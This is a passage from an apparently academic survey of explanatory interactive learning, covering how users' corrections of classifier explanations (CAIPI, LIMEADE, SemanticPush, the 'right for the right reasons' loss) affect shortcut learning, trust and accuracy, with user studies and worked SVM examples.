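$$C=\{\,j : |w_j|>0\ \text{ and the user believes that component } j \text{ is irrelevant}\,\}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of component $j$ in the explanation. This set cannot contain anything that the explanation leaves out. She has no way to report that the classifier should have used the ears, nor can she object to a watermark that the classifier uses but that did not make it onto LIME's short list. If she crosses out the snow and the retrained classifier relies on the fence behind the animal instead, it has complied with her correction.

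The user also cannot confirm that a reason is sensible when the label is wrong. For example, Inception labeled an acoustic guitar as electric because of its fretboard. A program that assumed that every wrong label had a wrong reason would train the network to ignore fretboards.

Most explanations probably have some components that a user would accept and others that she would not. Any component she leaves unmarked counts as accepted, although she may have stopped after marking the most glaring problem.

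### What "not relevant" can mean

Even a clear objection to one feature can have several meanings. Suppose that a classifier predicts whether someone has a high income by adding up contributions, and that long working hours add 1 for everybody. A user sees the explanation for a farmer and responds that the hours are not relevant. She could mean any of the following:

| Meaning | Contribution of long hours for the farmer | Contribution of long hours for an office worker |
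|---|---|---|
| No weight: hours should never count. | 0 | 0 |
| Less weight: hours should count, but only for 0.3. | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| No weight of its own: hours should count only in combination with certain jobs. | 0 | 1 |

A user who marks the word "hours" in the farmer's case may mean that hours should have no weight, or that their weight should depend on the job. Both changes have the same effect for the farmer. Only a different case, such as the office worker, can distinguish them, and the user has not been asked about one. A program that receives only her mark has to choose between the two meanings.

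The same ambiguity arises with photographs. To find the outline of a white wolf, a network has to compare its fur with the snow behind it. A user who crosses out the snow most likely means that snow should not count as evidence for "wolf", and she probably wouldn't object to the network using it to find where the animal ends. But if the program treats her mark as a rule that nothing in the background may affect the score, the network can't use the snow to find the outline either.

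Teso and Kersting acknowledge that a correction could also concern polarity or ranking, but their experiments use only relevance, which is the simplest to convert into training examples. Studies with people would need to test whether relevance is also what they most want to express.

### What people write when they can write anything

Ghai and colleagues studied this by letting people comment freely. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and analysed the answers of 36 of them. Participants judged from census data, such as a person's age, education and occupation, whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. The classifier was a logistic regression that learned by active learning, where it selected the cases it was least certain about for labelling and was retrained after each answer.

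Each participant answered 20 queries from a classifier that had started with two labelled examples, and 20 from one that had since been trained on 200 more correct labels. Twelve people gave only labels. Another twelve also saw the classifier's prediction and judged whether it was correct. The last twelve saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five features that had influenced it most, rated this explanation, and could add free-text comments. The classifier was trained on the labels but not on the comments or ratings.

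The twelve people who saw explanations left 258 comments in 480 trials. About 45% of these contained nothing that a model could learn from, often just agreement or disagreement. The other 142 fall into six groups:

| What the participant wanted or noticed | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Raise or lower a feature's weight | 81 | 57% |
| Remove a feature, reverse its direction or add one | 28 | 20% |
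| Rank or compare several features | 12 | 8% |
| Take account of how features combine | 10 | 7% |
| Question how the bars add up to a decision | 6 | 4% |
| Note that the explanations were changing over time | 5 | 4% |

CAIPI accepts only one correction, declaring a feature irrelevant. Comments of this kind are just part of the second group, so they make up at most a fifth of the usable comments, and people made them in fewer than 6% of the trials. People mostly wanted to adjust a weight, and they rarely gave a number. A typical request was that marital status should count "somewhat less".

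Ghai and colleagues describe this feedback as incremental, incomplete, imprecise and heterogeneous. Participants commented only on what clashed most with their expectations, so the median comment on weights mentioned one feature. Some asked for the same change in several consecutive trials, apparently with a target range in mind. The comments had no effect on the classifier, so any movement participants saw in the bars came from the labels. Participants also differed greatly in how many features they criticised and in whether they thought it fair to use a feature such as sex or race.

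The explanation influenced what people criticised. Participants who saw only a prediction wrote mainly about the person's job. Those who saw the bar chart commented on many more features, and some were surprised that the classifier treated being female as evidence against a high income, or being divorced as evidence for one. But only one participant asked for a feature that the chart did not show.

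Not everyone understood the chart. Besides bars for the five features, it had one for the "base chance", which was strongly negative because most people earn less than $80,000. One participant overlooked this bar and objected that all the information pointed to a high income while the classifier predicted a low one. A program that treated the comment as a correction would have tried to fix a calculation that was already correct.

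Explanations also affected the labels. Ghai and colleagues gave everyone practice cases first. People who did well on these gave better labels with explanations than with predictions alone, while people who did badly gave worse ones because they agreed more often with the classifier's mistakes. The evidence is tentative, with twelve people per group, but it suggests a risk for any feedback loop, since the users who most need help with a case may be the ones a bad explanation misleads. The explanations made no detectable difference to the classifiers. In all three groups, the early classifier gained 12 to 14 percentage points in accuracy over 20 queries and the late one gained almost nothing.

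Ratings require less effort than comments, and they carried some information. On average, participants gave higher ratings to explanations of correct predictions than to explanations of incorrect ones. There was also weak evidence that they rated explanations higher when they wrongly rejected a prediction than when they rightly rejected one. Among the predictions they accepted, however, the ratings did not distinguish correct from incorrect ones. Ghai and colleagues suggest that people may be more inclined to reject a label while half believing the reason than to accept a label while doubting the reason, which is the response CAIPI depends on.

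### Explanations, corrections and trust

Teso and Kersting expected explanations to help users decide how far to trust a model that is still learning, and tested this with a questionnaire. They asked 17 undergraduates from a deep-learning course to follow a program that was learning to classify black-and-white images of three by three pixels. An image was positive if its two top corners were white. In each of three sessions, the students saw the same five images with the same predictions, of which the first three were wrong and the last two right. One session had no explanations. In another, the explanations highlighted the two top corners from the fourth image onwards, and in the remaining one they never settled on the right pixels. These are the numbers of students who answered yes to each question:

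| Session | Has it learned to classify images correctly? | Has it learned the correct rule? | Would you like to check it on ten more images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 11 (65%) | 6 (35%) | 14 (82%) |
| Explanations that became correct | 13 (76%) | 11 (65%) | 12 (71%) |
| Explanations that stayed wrong | 5 (29%) | 2 (12%) | 7 (41%) |

The predictions were the same in all three sessions, so the explanations must account for most of these differences. Bad explanations also lowered the students' belief that the program classified images correctly, although its last two answers were right. This is reasonable because a program with the wrong rule will probably make mistakes later. Fewer students wanted more tests, presumably because they had already made up their minds.

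However, the students could not check whether the classifier used the highlighted pixels. They would presumably have trusted a program that always highlighted the top corners just as readily, whatever the classifier was using. They also watched an annotator supply labels and did not correct any explanations themselves, so the questionnaire measures how people react to reading explanations and cannot show how correcting them affects trust.

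The income study supports the same conclusion. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who gave only labels rated their trust in the early classifier at 3.1 and in the late one at 3.0, although the late one was more accurate (about 80%, against 67%). With explanations, trust was 2.4 for the early classifier and 3.0 for the late one. The explanations therefore lowered trust in the early classifier but did not raise trust in the late one.

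Asking users to correct a system might itself reduce their trust in it, because they spend their time on its mistakes. In a 2020 study by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, participants checked the outputs of a supposed face detector, which the researchers had prepared by hand. Some participants had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones around faces. Those who made corrections trusted the detector less and underestimated its accuracy, whether it improved, stayed the same or got worse over the three rounds.

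Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, extended this work with three experiments. The first used the same detector, now with a constant accuracy of 80%, and 107 participants who each saw three rounds of 30 images. Half only judged whether each output was right, and the others also corrected the boxes. Within each half, some participants believed that their feedback updated the detector between rounds and others did not. (It never did.)

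Honeycutt and colleagues state in their abstract that giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy when there was an objectively correct answer. The tests they report for this experiment give that claim little support. Correcting boxes had no significant effect on trust, and its effect on estimated accuracy just missed their threshold for significance (reported p = 0.050). The one significant difference between the two types of feedback was that people who corrected boxes thought the detector had changed more for the worse. Believing in the updates made no difference. Across all groups combined, estimated accuracy fell between the first and third rounds. The experiment also reused the 2020 data for two of its four groups, so it is not an independent replication.

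The other two experiments used text instead of faces. A classifier decided whether short passages came from a history or a computer science textbook, and listed the five words that contributed most to each decision. The researchers planted some faults for people to correct, such as making "hardware" count as evidence for history. Some participants only reviewed the outputs, some corrected the label and rated the words, and some also picked a better list of words. Among 144 people from Mechanical Turk, the type of feedback had no significant effect on trust, on estimated accuracy or on how relevant people found the explanations. The researchers repeated the experiment with 94 students, varying the order of the passages, and got the same result.

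Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to subjectivity. They reason that a box around a face has only one right place, so drawing it means correcting a faulty system's mistakes. People can reasonably disagree about which five words are most relevant, so choosing them feels more like teaching the system one's own view. This is plausible, but the researchers did not vary subjectivity within any of the experiments, and the tasks differ in other ways. As they point out, a box around a face is part of the detector's *output*. Moving it is therefore closer to correcting a label than an explanation. People corrected explanations only in the text experiments, where the researchers found no loss of trust.

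Honeycutt and colleagues found that participants thought the text classifier was becoming more accurate, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. Estimates rose in all groups, including the people who had given no feedback, so correcting the explanations cannot be the whole cause. The researchers suspect that people gradually came to accept the classifier's reasoning. A user who expects her corrections to help could easily mistake this growing acceptance for an improvement in the classifier and stop correcting it too early.

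### The cost of an answer

Corrections also take time, but few studies have measured how much. Most of Zaidan and colleagues' annotators took roughly twice as long when they also marked rationales, so a fair test of such corrections would compare 100 corrected examples with about 200 labelled ones. Teso and Kersting cite the same work as evidence that rationales can be easy to give, and cite Raghavan and colleagues as evidence that feedback on features is sometimes easier than labelling. Feedback can be easy to give and still add time when annotators also have to label the example.

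Reading explanations also takes effort. In the income study, people who gave only labels rated their mental workload at 2.1 out of 5 for the early classifier and 2.3 for the late one, while those who saw explanations rated it at 3.0 and 3.1. The increase was statistically significant only among people who knew something about AI, who may have studied the charts more closely. Explanations made the task less satisfying for participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

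The time people spend also depends on their incentives. In the text experiments, students took 24 minutes on average and Mechanical Turk workers took 19. Honeycutt and colleagues point out that the workers received a flat fee, so they earned more per hour by finishing faster, whereas the students could not get more credit by hurrying. These averages cover whole sessions, including questionnaires and waiting times, so we cannot tell from them how long a single correction takes.

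### Real users and simulated ones

Because people are slow and expensive, researchers often test training methods with a *simulated user*, a program that supplies corrections from a known answer key. Teso and Kersting evaluated CAIPI's training in this way. Their simulated user always gives the right label and marks every component that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant. The participants in the income study behaved quite differently:

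| | Simulated user | People who saw explanations in the income study |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | All correct | 63% correct for the early classifier, 55% for the late one |
| When they respond | Whenever the explanation contains a wrong component | Usable comments in 142 of 480 trials |
| What they cover | Every wrong component shown | Usually one feature |
| What they ask for | Ignore these components | Mostly a higher or lower weight |
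| Agreement | One answer key | Different views, for example on using sex or race |

For example, if every explanation contained two wrong components, the simulated user would mark 40 components over 20 queries. The participants each made an average of six usable comments per 20 queries, mostly about one feature, and few of these were requests to remove it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to people. The comments were optional, the participants were not experts, and active learning selected the hardest cases. Even one of the researchers, who knew the data well, agreed with the census records only 75% of the time. A radiologist whose job is to mark artefacts on scans would surely do better. But some carelessness remains even on easy tasks. Honeycutt and colleagues excluded anyone who recognised fewer than 75% of either the correct outputs or the errors, which removed 10 of the 104 students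 in their last experiment.

The answer key may also differ from what a person would say. To simulate corrections on newsgroup posts, Teso and Kersting used a feature-selection program to choose about a fifth of the words as relevant. A person reading a post about atheism might choose other words, and might reject some that do predict the topic. The remark that being female should not count against someone is such a correction. It would be legitimate even if the census data fully supported the classifier, but an answer key computed from the same data could not contain it.

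Teso and Kersting concede in a footnote that real corrections may be incomplete or noisy, especially from non-experts, and suggest giving less weight to the training examples made from them. This would limit the damage from wrong corrections, but it would also weaken the right ones and could not replace those that users never made. Ghai and colleagues propose changing the interface instead. Sliders could make people state how much a weight should change, and a program could ask them to confirm earlier corrections or could compare several people's answers. Each change would bring the feedback closer to what a simulated user supplies, but would also take more of people's time.

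## Corrections as changes to the training data

A standard training program accepts only labeled examples, so the simplest way to use a correction is to turn it into a change to those examples. This works for any classifier that can be retrained and requires no change to the training program. The change to the examples can be as crude as removing a word from every document.

### Deleting the features that people reject

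Ribeiro and colleagues tried this with the newsgroup classifier that distinguished atheism from Christianity partly by words in the message headers. They showed workers on Mechanical Turk ten posts, each with ten highlighted words, and asked which words the classifier should not use. A program removed those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. Ten people took part in the first round, which produced ten classifiers. In the second round, five new people repeated the task for each classifier, which produced 50 more. In the third, five new people did the same for each of those 50, which produced 250.

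Average accuracy on the religious web pages, which the workers never saw, rose from 57.3%. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so a chain of three people took just under eleven minutes to produce a classifier that generalised much better. Several rounds make sense because the header contains more than one predictive word. If someone deletes "Posting", the retrained classifier can still use "Host". Ribeiro and colleagues found that even with all the headers removed, the classifier picked up the names of people who posted often.

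The choice of posts made a difference. In one condition the program picked them at random. In the other it used SP-LIME, which first gives each word $j$ an importance

$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i |w_{ij}|}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the word's weight in the explanation of post $i$. It then picks posts one at a time, always taking the one whose explanation adds the most importance in words that the user has not yet seen. If two posts both highlight only "Posting" and "Host", the second adds nothing and the program skips it. With SP-LIME, each chain of workers removed 200 words on average, against 157 with random posts, and the classifiers ended up more accurate. The workers also agreed with each other to a surprising degree: at least half of them chose 174 of the 200 words, and all of them chose 68.

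Here real people supplied the corrections, and the test data came from a different source than the training data, which makes this better evidence than most of what follows. But the task suited the method, because the classifier and the workers both used words as features, so a program could carry out each request exactly. Photographs don't come with a separate "snow" feature that a program could delete. Deleting a word also removes it from every post, including those where it is informative. "Host" is a meaningless header word in one post and the communion wafer in another, and after the deletion the classifier can't use it in either.

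### Altered copies

Teso and Kersting's program CAIPI leaves the features alone and adds altered copies of individual examples. It starts with a small set of labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones, and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a case from the pool, usually one about which the current classifier is uncertain.
2. Predict its label and explain the prediction. The program runs LIME ten times and keeps the components that appear most often.
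3. Collect the user's label or correction.
4. Copy the case. For each component that the user crossed out, the program makes $c$ copies in which it replaces the component with a random value, with some alternative value, or with the corresponding part of another training example of the same class. The label stays the same.
5. Retrain on the labelled set, which now includes the case and its copies.

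The altered copies are the counterexamples. If a user crosses out three patches and $c$ is 5, the program adds 15 counterexamples. The loop ends when the user runs out of time or the classifier is good enough. In the preprint, Teso and Kersting suggest making only copies that would influence the current model. They also advise hiding explanations for the first few rounds, when the model has learned so little that its explanations may be arbitrarily bad.

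The kind of replacement used in step 4 can determine whether the correction has any effect. If every wolf in the training data stands in snow, the third option only replaces the background with snow from another wolf photograph.

If the program looks for uncertain cases in step 1, it will tend to pass over the photographs whose explanations need correcting, because a classifier that relies on snow is very confident about a wolf in the snow. Kiefer, Hoffmann and Schmid (2022), in *Semantic Interactive Learning for Text Classification*, likewise suspect that correct predictions made for the wrong reasons are rare in this kind of loop.

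### How one copy moves the weights

Teso and Kersting justify the copies with an argument about support vector machines (SVMs), which are linear classifiers that leave the widest gap, or margin, between two classes. Let $a$ be 1 if the photograph shows a wolf's shape and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be 1 if it shows snow and 0 otherwise. The SVM computes the score $w_a a+w_s s+b$ and labels the photograph "wolf" if the score is positive. Training requires a score of at least 1 for each wolf and at most −1 for each husky. Among the weights that meet these requirements, it picks those with the smallest $w_a^2+w_s^2$, which give the widest margin.

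Suppose that the training data consist of one wolf in the snow, (1, 1), and one husky without snow, (0, 0):

$$w_a+w_s+b\ge 1\qquad\qquad b\le -1$$

Together, these constraints require $w_a+w_s\ge 2$. The smallest weights that satisfy this are (1, 1), with $b=-1$, so the classifier relies equally on the animal and the snow. A husky in the snow scores 1 − 1 = 0, which is on the boundary.

Now a user crosses out the snow. The program adds the copy (1, 0), a wolf without snow, and with it a third constraint:

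$$w_a+b\ge 1$$

Since $b$ is at most −1, $w_a$ must be at least 2, and the smallest weights are now (2, 0). A husky in the snow scores −1, so the classifier gets it right.

The snow's weight falls to zero, even though no constraint rules out using the snow, because the animal's weight now satisfies all three constraints alone. Any weight on the snow would only increase the sum of squares. More generally, Teso and Kersting point out that if two examples both lie exactly on the margin, they have the same score, so the differences between them must have no net effect on it. Here the original and its copy both score 1 and differ only in the snow, so the snow's weight must be zero.

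The result depends on how much of the snow the program removes. If the copy is (1, 0.5), with half the snow left, the third constraint becomes $w_a+0.5w_s+b\ge 1$ and the weights become (1.6, 0.8). The classifier still uses the snow, though less than the animal.

The correction can fail when there is a second irrelevant cue. Suppose the wolf photograph also has a photographer's watermark, so the weights for animal, snow and watermark are ⅔ each. The user crosses out the snow and the watermark, and the program makes two copies, one without each cue. The new weights are (4/3, ⅔, ⅔). The animal's weight has doubled, but the other two are unchanged because each copy still contains one of the cues. A husky with snow and a watermark scores ⅔ + ⅔ − 1 = ⅓, so the classifier calls it a wolf, although the user gave the right correction. A single copy without either cue would have produced (2, 0, 0).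 In the general description of CAIPI, each copy alters one component, but in an illustration with Sudoku puzzles Teso and Kersting refill all the marked cells at once, which avoids the problem.

### What the copies achieved in tests

For their main test, Teso and Kersting used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes, and planted a shortcut in it. Each picture got a patch of four by four pixels in a random corner. In the training pictures the patch's shade depended on the class, and in the test pictures it was random. The classifier was a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network. For every training picture, the program added one, three or five copies with random pixels in the patch:

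| Copies per training picture | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| 1 | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| 3 | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 85.8% |

The first copy accounts for most of the gain. Training accuracy falls because the patch no longer predicts the class reliably, which is what the correction should achieve. (Penalising the network's gradients, which the next section covers, gave 85.3% on the test pictures.)

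The copies clearly removed most of the harm done by the patch, but the test does not show how much a person could achieve, because a program simulating a user supplied the corrections. It corrected every training picture, rather than cases selected by a loop, and knew exactly which pixels to randomise. A person would have to find the patch in the explanations first, and would then correct a few dozen pictures instead of tens of thousands.

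Another experiment had two valid rules and no planted fault. The pictures were grids of five by five pixels in four colours. Under the first rule, a picture was positive if its four corners had the same colour. Under the second, it was positive if the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Each picture satisfied both rules or neither, so both rules fitted the labels equally well. The simulated user chose one rule and crossed out every highlighted pixel that the rule did not use.

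These corrections had little effect on a standard SVM but worked on an L1 SVM, which minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values. Without corrections, the L1 SVM relied more on the top-row rule, but corrections favouring the corner rule shifted it towards that rule. Teso and Kersting explain that the standard SVM is unsuited to sparse rules, which depend on only a few features. It can satisfy the counterexamples while still using both rules. In the watermark example, with the same two copies, the weights (4/3, ⅔, ⅔) have a smaller sum of squares than (2, 0, 0), so a standard SVM keeps using the snow and the watermark. Their absolute values add up to 8/3 instead of 2, so an L1 SVM drops both cues.

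In both experiments, somebody had built an ambiguity into the data. Slany, Ott and colleagues (2022), in *CAIPI in Practice*, tested the program on data without one. A small convolutional network learned to distinguish chest CT scans from abdominal ones, and pullovers from T-shirts. It started with 100 labelled pictures and received 100 more, one per round, with zero, one, three or five counterexamples for each correction. In one version of the procedure, the user corrected explanations only when the label was right, and in the other, whether it was right or wrong.

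Corrections made no clear difference to accuracy or to the explanations. Going from zero to one counterexample raised the best accuracy in two of the four comparisons and lowered it in the other two, each time by less than one percentage point. Random variation alone produced differences of about that size. Without counterexamples, the two versions of the procedure are identical, yet their accuracy differed by 0.8 points on the scans and 1.3 points on the clothing. Slany and colleagues note that active learning alone already reached about 95%, which left little room for improvement. The 34-point gain from one copy on Fashion-MNIST therefore shows how much a correction can help when a shortcut ruins the test results, but there may be no measurable gain on ordinary data.

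Slany's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of Bamberg, *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, generalises CAIPI and examines how counterexamples affect a model. In a formal analysis of random forests, Slany finds that counterexamples make the decision boundary more likely to move, but that moving it does not necessarily improve predictions. One remedy is to check whether the corrected case is typical of the data, and to create no counterexamples if it is an outlier. In a simulation, this filter separated helpful counterexamples from unhelpful ones.

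The thesis also describes "catastrophic feedback forgetting", in which the user's annotations carry too little weight in the training data to affect the model's predictions. Suppose that snow matches the label in all of 1,000 training photographs, while the animal's shape, as far as the classifier can detect it, matches in only 950. If the user adds ten counterexamples to the snow rule, that rule makes ten errors and the shape rule makes fifty, so a classifier trained to minimise errors will still use the snow rule. The user would need more than fifty counterexamples to reverse this. A single copy was enough in the SVM example only because the animal's shape matched the label in every photograph. For tabular data, Slany proposes HYXIML, which combines the classifier's predictions with logical inference so that the rest of the data does not outweigh a user's annotation.

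### Feedback other than "ignore this"

Other programs change the data in response to feedback that CAIPI cannot accept.

*LIMEADE*, by Lee, Downey and colleagues (2020), lets the user vote a feature up or down. The program then collects or generates examples that contain the feature, labels them according to the vote, and retrains the model. For instance, a skateboarding detector wrongly fires on a picture of a skier because of the helmet. The user votes down the patch that shows the skis rather than the helmet, since skateboarders wear helmets too. The program finds the fifty most similar patches in a pool of unlabelled pictures and adds the pictures they came from as examples of "not skateboarding". It can give more weight to examples close to the original, because the user's advice may apply only to similar cases. For example, a reader who wants more papers about BERT, a language model,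 may not want biology papers about the BERT gene.

Lee and colleagues tested this on twenty detectors, such as "giraffe" or "motorcycle", each trained on one positive and one negative picture. Simulated advice on two further pictures raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points on average, compared with 8.2 for labelling two further pictures. Advice did better for 16 of the 20 classes. With ten training examples, however, advice added only 0.6 points, compared with 0.9 for labels. Even the small advantage in the first setting may be overstated, because Lee and colleagues used 800 labelled pictures per class to help choose the number of added pictures and their weight. A user who has labelled only two pictures would not have that data.

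Lee and colleagues also built the method into a public website that recommends computer science papers, showing four terms with each paper that users could vote up or down. In a study with 21 people, all said this version gave them more control than one where they could only rate papers, and 17 trusted it more. But when they rated recommendations without knowing which version had produced them, the ratings did not differ significantly, and the averages slightly favoured the version without votes on terms. Users also soon ran out of new terms to vote on, because a vote for "fairness" brought up papers about fairness, whose explanations again listed "fairness". They therefore made the website pick some less important terms at random, which gives users more to respond to but makes the explanation less accurate.

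LIMEADE doesn't let users mark a feature as irrelevant. A user who votes down the snow may only want the classifier to ignore it, but LIMEADE will label snowy photographs "not wolf", even those with wolves in them.

**SemanticPush** lets people say what a text classifier should have used. Kiefer and colleagues, who developed it, call CAIPI's feedback "destructive" because it can only remove features, and they object that it treats each word separately. SemanticPush first fits a topic model, which describes each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words, and then uses these topics in its explanations. For a news item about a bank that adjusted its rates, LIME lists "rate", "rates" and "discount" separately, while SemanticPush groups them as one topic with a weight of 0.288. When an expert corrects the topics, the program uses the topic model to generate new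 documents that reflect the correction. In experiments, again with a simulated expert, SemanticPush clearly outperformed CAIPI in the early rounds and needed fewer queries to reach high accuracy.

**FROTE** lets the user write a rule with a condition and a label. Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022) designed it for situations like that of a lender that has changed its policy but has made few decisions under the new one. The program generates artificial cases that meet the condition, gives them the rule's label and adds them to the training data. Alkan and colleagues report that models retrained this way followed the new rules more closely, across several datasets and types of model. Because a rule covers a whole region of cases, the program doesn't have to guess from one case what the user meant. However, the old decisions in that region still carry the old label, so the artificial cases have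 to outweigh them unless somebody relabels or removes the old ones.

**CINCER**, introduced in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Bontempelli and colleagues, 2021), changes labels. When the classifier's prediction suggests that a new example is mislabelled, CINCER searches the training data for an influential example that conflicts with it, shows the user both, and asks her to relabel either or both. If the classifier predicts "wolf" for a new photograph labelled "husky", the cause may be an old husky photograph mislabelled "wolf". Programs that check only new examples would never find that mistake. In the paper's experiments, cleaning the conflicting examples as well as the new ones led to better data and better models. Like other label corrections, though, this can't remove a shortcut from correctly labelled data.

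### Copies that make bad training examples

A counterexample is useful only if it is a reasonable example of its class. If the program replaces the snow with a grey patch, the classifier can detect grey as a third feature, which occurs only with wolves in the training data. In the SVM example, with features for animal, snow and grey, the original is now (1, 1, 0) and the copy is (1, 0, 1). The weights become (4/3, ⅔, ⅔), so the snow's weight has fallen only from 1 to ⅔ and the grey patch is now a shortcut too. Adding a husky on a grey background would bring the weights to (2, 0, 0), but CAIPI copies only the case that the user corrected. Filling the patch with random pixels would make it less uniform, but an image network may well learn to recognise noise as a texture.

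Even without such a mark, the copies may not resemble the data the classifier will later be used on. Slany and colleagues cut out the region that the user approved, then scaled, rotated and shifted it, which they say produced training pictures fundamentally different from the centred test pictures. Kiefer and colleagues warn that training on unrealistic copies can lead to errors on real data. Their program and several in Slany's thesis use generative models to make copies more plausible, and the thesis reports better image classification as a result. But making copies more plausible can work against the correction. If all the wolves in the data stand in snow, a wolf on grass is implausible by comparison, and a generator trained on that data might put the snow back.

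A program can't always change one feature without affecting others. Greying a few patches of an image doesn't remove the blur from its background, and greying a patch that contains both snow and a paw removes both. In tabular data, the obstacle is usually a second column that contains related information. If a user objects to the use of marital status, the program may change "married" to "never married" in a record that also lists the person as a husband. The altered copy describes an impossible person, and the classifier can still infer the original marital status from the other column.

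Changing an example may also make its label false. If a user crosses out "not" in the positive review "This movie is not bad" because she thinks such a common word can't matter, the program adds "This movie is bad" to the training data as a positive review. If a user thinks the classifier gives too much weight to the long hours of an office worker with a high income, CAIPI can only treat the hours as irrelevant, so it adds examples of people who work five hours a week and still have a high income.

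Teso and Kersting's experiments avoid such errors because the program recoloured pixels in the colour grids only in ways consistent with the label. The Sudoku illustration has the same restriction. This approach requires a program that can check the label, and a program that could do so for wolves would make training a classifier unnecessary. Alternatively, the user could check whether the label still holds for each copy, but three crossed-out patches with five copies each would add 15 questions.

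## Corrections as penalties on the explanation

Adding altered copies to the training data works only if a program can find a sensible replacement for the snow. The alternative is to leave the examples alone and change the training loss. The user's correction becomes an irrelevance mask, which marks the parts of one input that the model should not use. The loss then includes an explanation penalty, a term that grows when the model's explanation gives weight to the marked parts.

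### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed the loss that most later work modifies:

$$L=\underbrace{-\sum_n\ln p(y_n\mid x_n)}_{\text{right answers}}+\underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\ln p(k\mid x_n)\Bigr)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}+\underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{weight decay}}$$

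The first term is the ordinary prediction loss, added up over the training examples $n$.

The second term contains the correction. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the user marked feature $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative is the input gradient for that feature, computed on the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes $k$. Multiplying by $A_{nd}$ drops the unmarked features, and squaring penalizes positive and negative gradients equally. An example without a mask adds nothing to this term. Ross and colleagues found that log-probabilities worked better than probabilities, and that summing over classes gave slightly more stable results than using only the predicted class.

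The third term, weight decay, is the sum of the squared model weights $\theta_i$. It keeps the weights small, which makes the output change more gradually as the input changes. Many training programs routinely include it, but the gradient penalty depends on it.

Ross and colleagues decided against the alternative of requiring large gradients on the relevant features, because a model that is confident about an example should often have small gradients there too, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked features, since a person's mask may be imprecise. With a penalty, the model can still use a marked feature if doing so lowers the prediction loss enough.

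### One training step

A training step with this loss has five parts:

1. The program runs a batch of examples through the model and computes the prediction loss.
2. It runs backpropagation down to the inputs, which gives the input gradients.
3. It multiplies these by the masks, squares and adds them, and adds the result, times $\lambda_1$, to the loss.
4. It runs backpropagation again, this time through all the previous calculations, to find how the total loss responds to each weight.
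5. It moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the total.

The two-cue wolf classifier from the first section has weight $u$ on the snow and $v$ on the animal, and $u=v=2$ fits the labels as well as $u=0$, $v=4$. Suppose the user masks the snow behind a wolf, $\lambda_1$ is 0.1, there is no weight decay, and each step moves a weight by a tenth of the loss's derivative. At $u=v=2$, the prediction loss alone would raise both weights by 0.002. Adding the penalty lowers $u$ to 1.96 and leaves $v$ at almost exactly 2. Over many steps, $u$ shrinks towards zero and $v$ grows to compensate.

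The second and fourth parts explain why the method needs a differentiable model. A random forest's input gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the penalty would be zero however much the forest relied on the snow. The explanation must also be a differentiable function of the weights, and fast enough to recompute for each example at every step. LIME in its usual form is neither, because it samples copies at random and drops components from its list. In rough timings on a laptop, Ross and colleagues needed 1.54 seconds to explain one handwritten digit with LIME and 0.000045 seconds with a gradient. One pass through a training set of 60,000 digits would take about 26 hours with LIME and about three seconds with gradients.

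The usual way to choose $\lambda_1$ is to try several values and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, this method favours a model that uses the shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about the same size. In their tests, missing this balance by a factor of ten made little difference, but a value that was far too high reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

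### What the first tests showed

Ross and colleagues built Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square indicates the class only in the training pictures, like the patch that Teso and Kersting later added to pictures of clothing. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training pictures but 55% on the test pictures. With masks over the squares, its test accuracy matched the 96% it achieves on digits without squares.

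They also invented the two-rule colour grids that Teso and Kersting later used. Their network always learned the corner rule until they masked the corners. It then switched to the top-row rule, though it used a mixture of the two over a wide range of penalty strengths. The switch took about 1,000 masked pictures, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when the program put masked pictures into every training batch. A small number of corrections may therefore be enough if the training program reuses them often.

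Masks can also reduce the amount of data a model needs. When Ross and colleagues masked everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 pictures, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. But masking only the corners lowered accuracy until there were enough pictures, perhaps because the remaining rule is harder to learn. So a user's correction may make the model worse at first, even if the correction is right.

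In all these tests, the researchers knew where the fault was and could mask it automatically. When nobody knows where the fault is, they suggest training a model, masking the features with the largest gradients, and training another. An expert can then compare several models that are right for different reasons and pick one. On Decoy MNIST, the second model was already as accurate as a network trained without decoys, although some models in later rounds relied on the grey squares again.

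### A plant scientist's correction

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the loss to a fault that nobody had introduced deliberately. They wanted to detect Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease, in sugar beet. They cut discs from healthy and infected leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient jelly), and photographed each disc on up to five consecutive days. This gave 2,410 images, 504 of them of healthy leaves. The images were hyperspectral, recording many wavelengths of light, including some beyond the visible range. The researchers also extracted an ordinary colour version.

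A convolutional network classified the hyperspectral images with 99% accuracy, which seemed too high because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network focused on the agar when the leaf was infected. The agar did reflect light differently under infected leaves, so the pattern was real, but it would be useless in a field.

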